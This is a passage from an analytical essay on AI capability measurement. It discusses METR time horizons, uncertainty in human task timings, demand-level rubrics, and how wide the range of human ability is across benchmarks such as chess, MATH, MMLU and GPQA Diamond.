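METR's formula assumes that it does. A step from 3 minutes to 30 then counts as much as a step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f, the same for every model, which could rise at different rates but never fall:

logit(P) = α(C − f(log₂ t))

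In a fuller version of the formula, tasks of equal length could also differ in difficulty, and related tasks could share part of that difference.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so a model needed much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions of their formula on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and both were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, both versions nearly agree with the straight line. The correction therefore mainly affects the GPT-4 period, when some of the growth in horizons required little growth in capability.

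Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the capabilities C from their fuller formula. By shifting and stretching the scale of C, they reproduced the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their own formula, which account for the flat region, matched METR's less well. METR's horizons are therefore better read as capability scores labelled in minutes than as exact task lengths, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

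The straight line might also fail above 30 hours, where there are no tasks to check it, or outside software. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a fit would still produce a time horizon, but an increase in it could mean very little.

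### How uncertain are the human times?

METR's fit treats each task's length as exact, although that length often comes from timing a few people or from an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals for models' horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

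Errors that affect all the tasks in the same way matter more. Suppose the people METR timed were consistently faster than other professionals by the usual spread between individuals. Typical professionals would then need 2.3 times as long for each task, and every model's horizon would be 2.3 times longer. If the timed people were slower by the same amount, the horizons would be 2.3 times shorter. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

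METR's estimates of human working time probably contain some error, which could make its time horizons too short or too long. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who know the context of the work, which would make the horizons too long.

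Random errors in the recorded human times can also lengthen the horizons of the best models. Some tasks have a very long recorded time only because the people who attempted them happened to be slow. These tasks are easier than they appear, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

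The 80% horizons are more disputed. METR's note suggests that errors in the human times have made these horizons about 20% too short. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR's model doesn't allow tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. Moss adds that correcting this would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, since it lowers the whole trend without changing its direction much.

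### Converting capability units into working time

Ho and colleagues connected their capability scale to METR's horizons. They took the models that had both numbers, fitted a line to a random 60% of them, and kept the rest for checking. The result is

minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Combining benchmarks gives a better guide to the time horizon than a typical single benchmark does. The R² is 0.85 for the combined benchmarks, compared with a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data.

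Each additional unit of capability (C) multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69), or about 40. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to 3.8 minutes, and its measured horizon is about 4 minutes. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 converts to 3 hours, somewhat more than METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. The formula is less sensible at the lower end, where a capability of 0, the difficulty of WinoGrande, converts to 0.6 seconds.

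The two scales also give similar rates of progress. METR's tenfold yearly increase equals ln(10)/3.69 = 0.62 units of C, or about 15 ECI points, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

The index and METR's time horizons agree less well on today's best models, which score far above the models in the original fit. GPT-6 Astra's index score of 169 converts to about 57 hours, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 to about 125 hours. METR's longest reported horizon, 27 hours, corresponds to only 164 points. The new tasks may be harder for AI than their length suggests, or the relationship between score and hours may change at this level. Either would make it unsafe to convert a high index score into hours without testing the model on METR's tasks.

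The formula also fails for people. It gives the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's Average Human (C = 0.9), Skilled Generalist (1.7) and Domain Expert (2.4) horizons of 17 seconds, 5 minutes and 72 minutes, but professionals regularly finish projects that take them days. A person and an AI model with the same average benchmark score can differ greatly in how long they can keep working towards a goal, so a conversion fitted to models can't be used for people.

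### What would place people on the time scale?

METR's scale orders tasks by how long one skilled group takes to complete them. It doesn't place that group on the scale, and it gives no information about novices. To place people, we need to know how often they succeed at tasks of each length.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes a step in this direction by fitting a success curve to METR's own human attempts. It then finds the task length at which the human curve and a model's curve cross. Below that length, the model is more reliable than the people METR tested. With H for the human group and M for the model, the crossing point t* is given by

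log₂ t* = (α_M C_M − α_H C_H) / (α_M − α_H)

Suppose the people have a 50% point of 32 hours and a slope of 0.3, and the model has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6. The curves cross at 7.5 minutes, where both succeed 92% of the time. If the model's horizon doubles to 4 hours and nothing else changes, the crossing point quadruples to 30 minutes.

In the real data, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Extending that trend suggests that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But as the example shows, a crossing point can grow much faster than capability simply because the two slopes are similar. If the slopes were equal, there would be no crossing point. The human curve also depends on how long people try before giving up, which may depend more on pay than on skill.

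A better study would give the same tasks to several groups with stated levels of experience, such as students, recent graduates and senior engineers. It would record failures as well as successes and set a time limit long enough for the hardest tasks. Each group would then have its own curve of success rate against task length. The distance between the task lengths at which two groups succeed 50% of the time would be a human range, measured in doublings.

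The researchers would also have to assign people to tasks at random. ErnestScribbler warns that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but lacked the data to test this. If so, the long tasks' measured times are shorter than they would be if the people who did the short tasks had done them too. This could distort both the horizons and the doubling time.

The distance between tasks on a working-time scale can depend on whose time we use. Suppose one task takes experts 10 minutes and novices 20, while another takes experts 640 minutes and novices 5,120. The tasks are six doublings apart in expert time and eight in novice time. A model that advances from the first to the second in 21.6 months doubles its time horizon every 3.6 months on the expert scale and every 2.7 months on the novice scale. If novices can't do the second task at all, it can't be placed on the novice scale.

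### Rating tasks by what they demand

Working time combines everything that makes a task hard into one number, while the ADeLe Team's rival method rates each cause separately. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge.

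The other two cover features that make a task harder without demanding more of any ability. One is atypicality, which allows for the chance that a model has seen a similar question in training. The other is volume, the amount of work in the task. For example, a model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

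Each rubric describes its levels in words and gives three examples of each. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known puzzle about false beliefs might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally looks for her marble in the basket where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it to a box. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of these ratings against human judgments.

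They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each model and each kind of demand, they plotted the share of correct answers against the demand level and found the level at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's 50% horizon uses the same threshold, but this method gives each model 18 numbers, one for each kind of demand.

The profiles show differences that would be lost in a single number. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length gained more in quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and modelling other minds.

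### Do the ratings predict success?

A benchmark average is a poor guide to individual questions. Zhou and colleagues mention that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but we can't tell from that score whether it will solve a particular easy or hard one. They trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, using the questions' demand levels and each model's results. It predicted better than programs that worked directly from the text, including fine-tuned language models. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not used in training.

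That is a harder test than fitting scores the analyst already has, and it suggests that the rubrics capture some of the reasons models fail. But it doesn't show that the same levels predict human success. A language model also did the rating, and even without access to test results, it could have rated tasks by what is difficult for language models.

The profiles also account for failures caused by a shortage in a single ability, which composite scales can miss. Suppose a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis formula, a surplus on one axis can make up for a shortage on another whenever the benchmark draws on both. If mathematics had enough weight, that formula would predict that a brilliant mathematician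 could answer a question written in a language they can't read.

### How common is each level among people?

A profile compares a model with the rubrics. To compare it with people, we need to know how many people can meet each level. According to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, the original scales followed a rule of thumb in which each level is ten times rarer than the one below. The share of the world's population able to answer a question at level L would be

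p = √10 × 10^(−L)

This gives 32% at level 1, 3.2% at level 2 and about 1 person in 32,000 at level 5. It was not a measurement, and not every user of such rubrics relies on it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a similar set of levels, designed so that most adults would meet level 1 and only a small minority would meet level 5. It does not claim that the levels match fixed proportions of the population, or that level 4 in one ability is equivalent to level 4 in another.

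Romero and colleagues tried to calibrate the levels with real human results on questions from the PISA and TIMSS school tests, the public ICAR reasoning tests, the UK Biobank health study and the ReliabilityBench test collection. None of the groups tested represents the whole world, so they gave a language model each question, the observed success rate and a description of the people tested. They then asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly.

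For each kind of demand, they selected the questions on which that demand was the highest and compared the rated levels with the estimated shares. The slope gives a base B, so each level is B times rarer than the one below. The last column of the table gives B cubed.

| Kind of demand | Base B | How much rarer level 4 is than level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule of thumb | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 times |
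| Attention | 17 | 4,900 times |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Hardly at all |

A model at level 4 in volume and knowledge would not be equally exceptional in both by human standards. In comprehension, the ratings barely distinguish rare abilities from common ones. For modelling other minds, the estimated share of people with the ability rose with the level instead of falling, probably because levels 3 and 4 had too few questions.

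The bases depend on the accuracy of the language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving language models one subgroup's results, such as those of younger people, and asking for the success rate of the full sample. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the ranking of questions worse on TIMSS, the more varied test.

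Even these checks are easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose results the language model had to estimate. Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on these questions.

The human data also contain little information about rare abilities. If only 1 person in 32,000 can answer a level 5 question, a random sample would need about 320,000 people to include ten who can. Many of the questions are also multiple-choice, and a 25% chance of guessing correctly corresponds to level 1.1 by the formula above. Without a correction for guessing, results on such a question could never show that an ability is rare. This may partly explain why some of the estimated bases are so low.

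A more basic problem is that a rare ability is not necessarily difficult to acquire. Few people can read Icelandic, but most people who grow up in Iceland learn to. On a scale based on the share of the world's population that can answer each question, a simple question in Icelandic would rank above a hard question in English. This matters most for knowledge, where specialists differ from other people largely in what they have chosen to study. If more people studied chemistry, chemistry questions would move down the scale without becoming easier for a beginner.

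Researchers could still use the rubrics to measure the distance from novice to expert without these population estimates. They could give the rated questions to students and specialists in one field and find the level at which each group succeeds half the time. The questions already have levels, so a few dozen people per group might be enough if each person answered many questions. If chemistry students reached level 2 in knowledge and professional chemists level 4, the human range would be two levels. The chemists' level would then be 26 times rarer in the world's population than the students' under the calibrated base, or 100 times rarer under the original rule of thumb.

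## How wide is the human range, and does its width differ between domains?

If the distance from a weak performer to a brilliant one is short, AI models will cross it quickly and people will have little warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks it is short. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he says people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein close together just beyond them, and continues far beyond Einstein. He argues that both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so their brains have nearly the same design. Chimpanzees have these structures too, so sharing them doesn't show how small the difference between people is.

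The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this picture to AI in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk. He expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. He expects it to surpass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

*The range of human intelligence*, by the AI research project AI Impacts, argues that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. The project wants to measure the range by how hard it is to build a machine that performs at each level, and notes that people's results differ enormously even within a profession. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for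 university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But AI Impacts doesn't know how much of this variation comes from general ability and how much from learning or motivation.

### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts also dated machines' progress on individual tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) covers chess, and companion pages cover English draughts, Go, the strategy video game StarCraft, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

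| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner level | Years from beginner to upper level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | Better than any person |
| English draughts | About 4 | About 38 | Better than any person |
| Go | 0 to 19 | More than 30 | Better than any person |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 21 | High professional |
| ImageNet | More than 14 | 3 | Trained person |

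In chess, programs made nearly all their progress up to the human record within the human range. ImageNet better fits Bostrom's picture of a narrow human range, since programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

The dates are approximate. AI Impacts takes the starting point for chess, a rating of 800 in 1957, from a diagram that cites no source. It also considers the sources for early programs unreliable. It ends the period in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. Ending it with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years.

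The upper levels also differ, since on ImageNet the level is a person who has practised sorting photographs, while in chess it is the record in a game that millions of people play. An average club player, rated about 1500, is only a third of the way from a beginner to the chess record. At their average pace, programs would have covered that third in about 16 years.

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range. Chess programs took 49 years to gain the 2,082 Elo points between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen's record rating, or about 42 points a year. Language models gained 2,197 points on the programming site Codeforces in 17 months, between o1-preview and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Points in chess and programming aren't quite equivalent, but that can hardly explain a pace more than 35 times faster. The long crossing in chess is therefore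 evidence of slow progress at least as much as of a wide range.

AI Impacts is cautious about generalizing from these histories. Most of the cases it knows well are board games, and the time past systems took to cross the human range would be a poor guide if future AI progressed differently, for example by improving itself.

### Learning ability and competence

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* argues that the two sides are partly talking about different things, competence (what somebody can do now) and learning ability (how readily they acquire new competence). Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since the age of five, so an easy win over someone who never plays tells us little about the difference between their brains. The essay claims that people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. It contrasts the Go champion Lee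 Sedol, who had played about 50,000 games, with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which needed about a hundred million to reach the same level.

One objection is that some people can't learn calculus however hard they try. The essay replies that if one randomly chosen part were broken in each of a hundred identical machines, some would stop, some would slow down and others would run as before, although they all had the same design. AI Impacts similarly argues that harmful mutations would produce differences in ability among people whether or not the human brain was hard to improve.

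If this is right, people's brains can be very similar while their competence, which is what benchmarks measure, varies widely. Neither fact determines how long AI will take to get from one level of competence to another. A physicist and a chemist score differently on a chemistry test mostly because they studied different subjects, but a developer can train one model on the textbooks of both fields. A gap that takes people years of study to close may take AI developers less time.

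### The width on a single benchmark

To measure the range directly, we can place novices and experts on the same benchmark with the inverted curve, C = D + logit(score)/α. Subtracting the novices' position from the experts' removes the difficulty D, so the width W is

W = [logit(expert score) − logit(novice score)] / α

The width of the range on one benchmark therefore depends only on the two scores and the slope. The table gives the numerator of the fraction for published pairs of scores. The last column adjusts each score s for the guess rate g by replacing it with (s − g)/(1 − g).

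| Benchmark | Lower group | Upper group | Logits apart | After adjusting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Computer science PhD student, 40% | Olympiad gold medalist, 90% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | Crowd workers, 34.5% | Estimated experts, 89.8% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhDs from other fields, 21.9% | Specialists, 81.2% | 2.7 | No finite value |
| GPQA Diamond | PhDs from other fields, 21.9% | Specialists in another study, 69.7% | 2.1 | No finite value |

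The adjustment doesn't affect MATH, where test takers write out an answer instead of choosing from a list.

### Six students and twenty problems

The MATH scores come from a very small test, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Six university students had one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems, doing all calculations by hand. The student who disliked mathematics solved 8, one who was ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The three-time gold medalist and a student who had taken part in the US national olympiad several times each solved 18.

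The width depends heavily on which student represents the generalists. The medalist is 2.6 logits above the student who solved 8 problems, 1.6 above the one who solved 13, and 1.1 above the one who solved 15. With only twenty questions per person, chance could also change these gaps a lot. A rough 95% interval for the 2.6-logit gap (90% versus 40% correct) is 0.9 to 4.3 logits, even if we assume the two students represent their groups perfectly.

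The width also depends on the medalist's two mistakes, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as small arithmetic errors. It would be 3.3 logits if the medalist had avoided one of them and infinite if the medalist had avoided both. The largest finite width that 20 problems can produce is 5.9 logits, between someone who solves one and someone who solves 19.

### An expert in 57 subjects

MMLU has far more questions, but its expert accuracy is an estimate rather than the score of a group of people who took the test. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used the 95th percentile of human results on the exams its questions came from, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing questions. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess.

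The result describes someone who would be among the best examination candidates in all 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry. A specialist who scored 89.8% in one subject and only matched the crowd workers in the other 56 would average 35.5% if every subject counted equally, one point above the crowd workers. Real specialists know more than crowd workers outside their own field, but most of the 3.8 logits could come from combining the knowledge of many people.

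The width is also sensitive to the lower score, because that score is close to the 25% that guessing would earn. Adjusting for guessing lowers it from 34.5% to 12.7%. If the crowd workers had scored 30% instead, the adjusted width would be 4.5 logits, and at 40% it would be 3.2. A few careless or unusually diligent workers could move the width by more than half a logit.

### A test chosen to separate the groups

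On GPQA Diamond, PhDs from other fields scored below chance, so they have no position on the scale once we adjust for guessing. The unadjusted width of 2.7 logits counts correct guesses as knowledge. We can't replace it with a better figure, because a score at the guess rate hardly distinguishes someone who knows 5% of the answers from someone who knows 1%. The specialists, who scored 81.2%, would be 4.0 logits above the other PhDs in the first case and 5.7 in the second.

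GPQA Diamond also keeps only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This makes the human range look wider than it would on a typical set of questions from the same field. This selection can even push a recorded score below chance. Suppose three people guess at random on a large set of four-option questions, and a benchmark keeps only the questions that at most one of them gets right. Their recorded answers to those questions would average 17% correct, but each person would still average 25% on a new set.

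The width measured on this benchmark therefore partly reflects the compilers' choices. It is also uncertain because the two groups of specialists have adjusted scores 0.7 logits apart.

### Why these widths can't be ranked

Even if the scores were exact, we would have to divide each range in logits by the benchmark's slope to get its width. The human range is 2.6/α wide on MATH and 3.8/α wide on MMLU, where α is each benchmark's own slope. The range is wider on MMLU only if MMLU's slope is less than 1.45 times MATH's.

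Slopes vary by more than that. Epoch AI's figures for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, 0.08 and 0.21 per ECI point, differ by a factor of 2.6. If the slope were 0.08 for MATH and 0.21 for MMLU, the human range would be about 33 ECI points wide on MATH and 18 on MMLU. If the slopes were swapped, the widths would be 12 and 47. These widths are not estimates for MATH and MMLU, but they show that the order could easily reverse.

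A fitted slope would not fully settle the comparison, because it would normally come from AI models and might not hold for people.

### The tiers in compute and years

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's joint fit places all its human tiers on one scale, so it needs no separate slope. After converting the tiers to Ho and colleagues' scale, we can divide each distance by k ln 10 to get orders of magnitude of training compute, or by the trend of 0.55 units a year to get years.

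| Distance | Capability units | OOM at k = 0.12 | OOM at k = 0.168 | OOM at k = 0.22 | Years at the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled Generalist to Domain Expert | 0.78 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Average Human to Domain Expert | 1.55 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Domain Expert to Top Performer | 1.55 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Average Human to Top Performer | 3.10 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

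With the central value of k, a developer would need about 100 times more compute to take a fixed recipe from generalist to expert, and about 100 million times more to take it from the Average Human to the Top Performer. With the other values of k, the second figure ranges from about a million to more than 100 billion.

The conversion between the two scales also multiplies every distance by 0.78. Without the conversion, dividing the lab's own numbers by k would give 2.6 OOM instead of 2.0, and 10.3 OOM instead of 8.0.

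The position of each tier is a larger source of error. The Average Human's score on school science questions implied a much higher capability than the joint fit did (2.03 on the lab's scale instead of 0.55). If 2.03 were right, the distance from the Average Human to the Domain Expert would fall from 4.0 OOM to 1.0, and the distance to the Top Performer from 8.0 to 5.0. If the benchmarks had a slope of 1 on the lab's scale, an error of five percentage points in the Top Performer's scores could shorten the full range to 7.1 OOM or lengthen it to 9.5.

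The tiers also mix domains. The Average Human's position comes from school science and MMLU, while the Top Performer's comes from competition mathematics and locating photographs on a map. The Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert share only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and the generalists scored below chance on it. So even the seemingly modest figure of 2 orders of magnitude depends on comparing different tests using slopes fitted to AI models.

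### How far the compute figures extrapolate

A distance of 8 OOM is far wider than the range of compute covered by the models used to estimate k. In the Llama 2 family, for example, the largest model used only about ten times as much training compute as the smallest. If a recipe reached the Average Human's level with 10²² FLOP, it would need 10³⁰ FLOP to reach the Top Performer's. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but 10³⁰ is 10,000 times that, so nobody can check whether capability would keep rising in a straight line.

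Hendrycks and colleagues made such an extrapolation for the MATH benchmark in 2021. They calculated that, on the trend at the time, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, nearly 24 orders of magnitude more than the largest model they tested. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms, and models did later pass 40% at far smaller sizes. An estimate that assumes a fixed training recipe can therefore be enormous even when models are only a few years from reaching the score.

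The estimates in years don't involve k, but they assume that progress continues at a constant pace. At 0.35 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues found for the period before April 2024, crossing the full range would take 8.9 years. At the later pace of 0.69 units a year, it would take 4.5 years. The lab's own trend line gives 58 months, from December 2022 to October 2027.

These years offer some support to both sides of the dispute. About 65 years passed between the chess program of 1957 and when the lab's trend line reached the Average Human, and the line crosses the rest of the range in under five years. That resembles Bostrom's picture more than the history of chess does. But five years is long enough for people to notice the progress and respond, and counting from 1957 favors Bostrom's view, since nobody then was trying to build a model that could answer questions on 57 subjects.

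### Chess, programming and school mathematics

Domains with many human results should give a better comparison. The next table shows their spreads in logits. The figure for TIMSS, the international school test, assumes that capability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and uses an illustrative slope of 1.7.

| Domain | People compared | Logits apart |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Median contestant to leader | 15 |
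| Chess | Beginner to record | 12.0 |
| Chess | Average club player to record | 8.0 |
| Programming contests | Median contestant to 94th percentile | 4.4 |
| School mathematics (TIMSS) | Median student to 95th percentile | 2.8 |

Most of the differences between domains come from whom the analysts compared, so these rows don't establish that the range is widest in programming, then in chess, and narrowest in school mathematics. Programming appears in both the first and fourth rows because the leader is much further from the median than someone at the 94th percentile is. A test of one school grade has no equivalent of that leader.

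Programming still has a wider spread than school mathematics when we compare people near the 95th percentile, but the programmers chose to enter contests, whereas the students were randomly sampled. The skills of people who enter contests for years have had more time to diverge, while students in one grade have had similar amounts of teaching.

A logit also depends on how much work counts as one item. In chess an item is one game, and on Codeforces it is an attempt at one problem. Suppose a player has a 64% chance of winning each game against an opponent, with no draws. The player then has a 70% chance of winning a best-of-three match, so the two are 0.58 logits apart if we count games and 0.87 if we count matches. Counting matches would widen the whole range by at least half without any change in skill.

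The length of the test also limits the measured width. A 20-problem test can't produce a finite width above 5.9 logits, but rating systems can reach 15 by connecting players through many overlapping contests. A 15-logit gap means odds of more than three million to one, which nobody could observe directly.

Converting the chess and tier ranges to compute doesn't make them comparable, because the chess figure refers to compute for choosing moves during a game and the tier figure refers to training compute. At 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, the chess range from beginner to record equals 8.6 orders of magnitude, which is only coincidentally close to the 8.0 between the Average Human and the Top Performer.

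Because of these problems, chess, programming and mathematics can't be ranked by width, and there is even less basis for comparing chemistry with law. The data do support a coarser contrast between elementary and specialist material. Whatever unit is used, novices are much further below the top of a specialist test than of an elementary one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe common-sense tests as covering abilities that almost every child has, and MMLU as covering subjects that people must study. Crowd workers scored 92% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, whereas people with PhDs did no better than chance outside their own fields on GPQA Diamond.

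Comparisons within one domain are safer than comparisons between domains. On the Elo scale for chess, the gap between an average club player and the record rating is twice the gap between a beginner and an average club player. These gaps can be compared because both are calculated from chess games with the same rating formula.

### Data that would allow a ranking

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has asked for results from experts on easy and medium benchmarks and from average people on hard ones, with similar coverage across different kinds of skill. A study that could rank domains by the width of the human range would also test the same people in several domains. It might recruit beginners, students, recent graduates and specialists in chemistry, law and programming, and give everyone questions from all three fields. Specialists in one field would be educated outsiders in the other two.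 Differences in width then couldn't result from testing crowd workers in one domain and PhDs in another.

Each domain would need questions from elementary to expert level, so that every group got some right and some wrong. Beginners and specialists might have no useful questions in common, but students could link the two groups by answering both easier and harder ones. The researchers would have to choose the questions without looking at how well they separated the groups, and check that each question worked similarly for people and models.

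AI models would provide a common unit. Suppose a developer trains one recipe at several sizes and tests every size on the same questions as the people. If log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F, then in each domain

logit(score) = s × log₁₀ F + constant

Here s is the gain in logits from ten times more compute. The width of the human range in orders of magnitude is

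OOM = [logit(expert score) − logit(novice score)] / s

The gain s equals αk ln 10, so measuring s directly removes the need to estimate the benchmark's slope and k separately. Suppose novices score 40% and experts 90% in both chemistry and law, a distance of 2.6 logits. If tenfold more compute adds 0.65 logits in chemistry and 1.3 in law, the human range is 4 OOM wide in chemistry and 2 in law.

That ranking would apply to one training recipe. A model trained on more chemistry text might show a different gain, so the researchers should repeat the test with several recipes to see whether the order stays the same. They would also need models that score between the novices and the experts, to avoid another long extrapolation.

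Such a study would not need thousands of people. Suppose 30 people in each group answer 50 questions per domain, about half of them correctly, and the people in a group typically differ from their group's average by 1 logit. The standard error is then about 0.19 logits for a group's average and 0.27 for the width of a range. If different people are tested in each domain, the standard error of the difference between two widths is about 0.38, so the study could detect a difference of about 0.75 logits. Nearly all of this error comes from differences between people, so recruiting more participants would help much more than adding questions. Uncertainty in s would add to these errors.

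*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, provides some of the data needed to measure the human range. Its human teams include computer science students with olympiad experience, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad medals, and five researchers with PhDs. They worked on benchmark questions with well-defined answers, so people and models can be compared on the same material. But the comparison is limited to mathematics, and it covers only the upper part of the range, since even the computer science team includes bronze medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

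Recording how long each participant had studied each subject would also help. If people who had studied for the same amount of time had similar scores, most of the range would reflect teaching and practice, as *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* predicts. If their scores still differed widely, differences in learning ability would have to account for more of the range.
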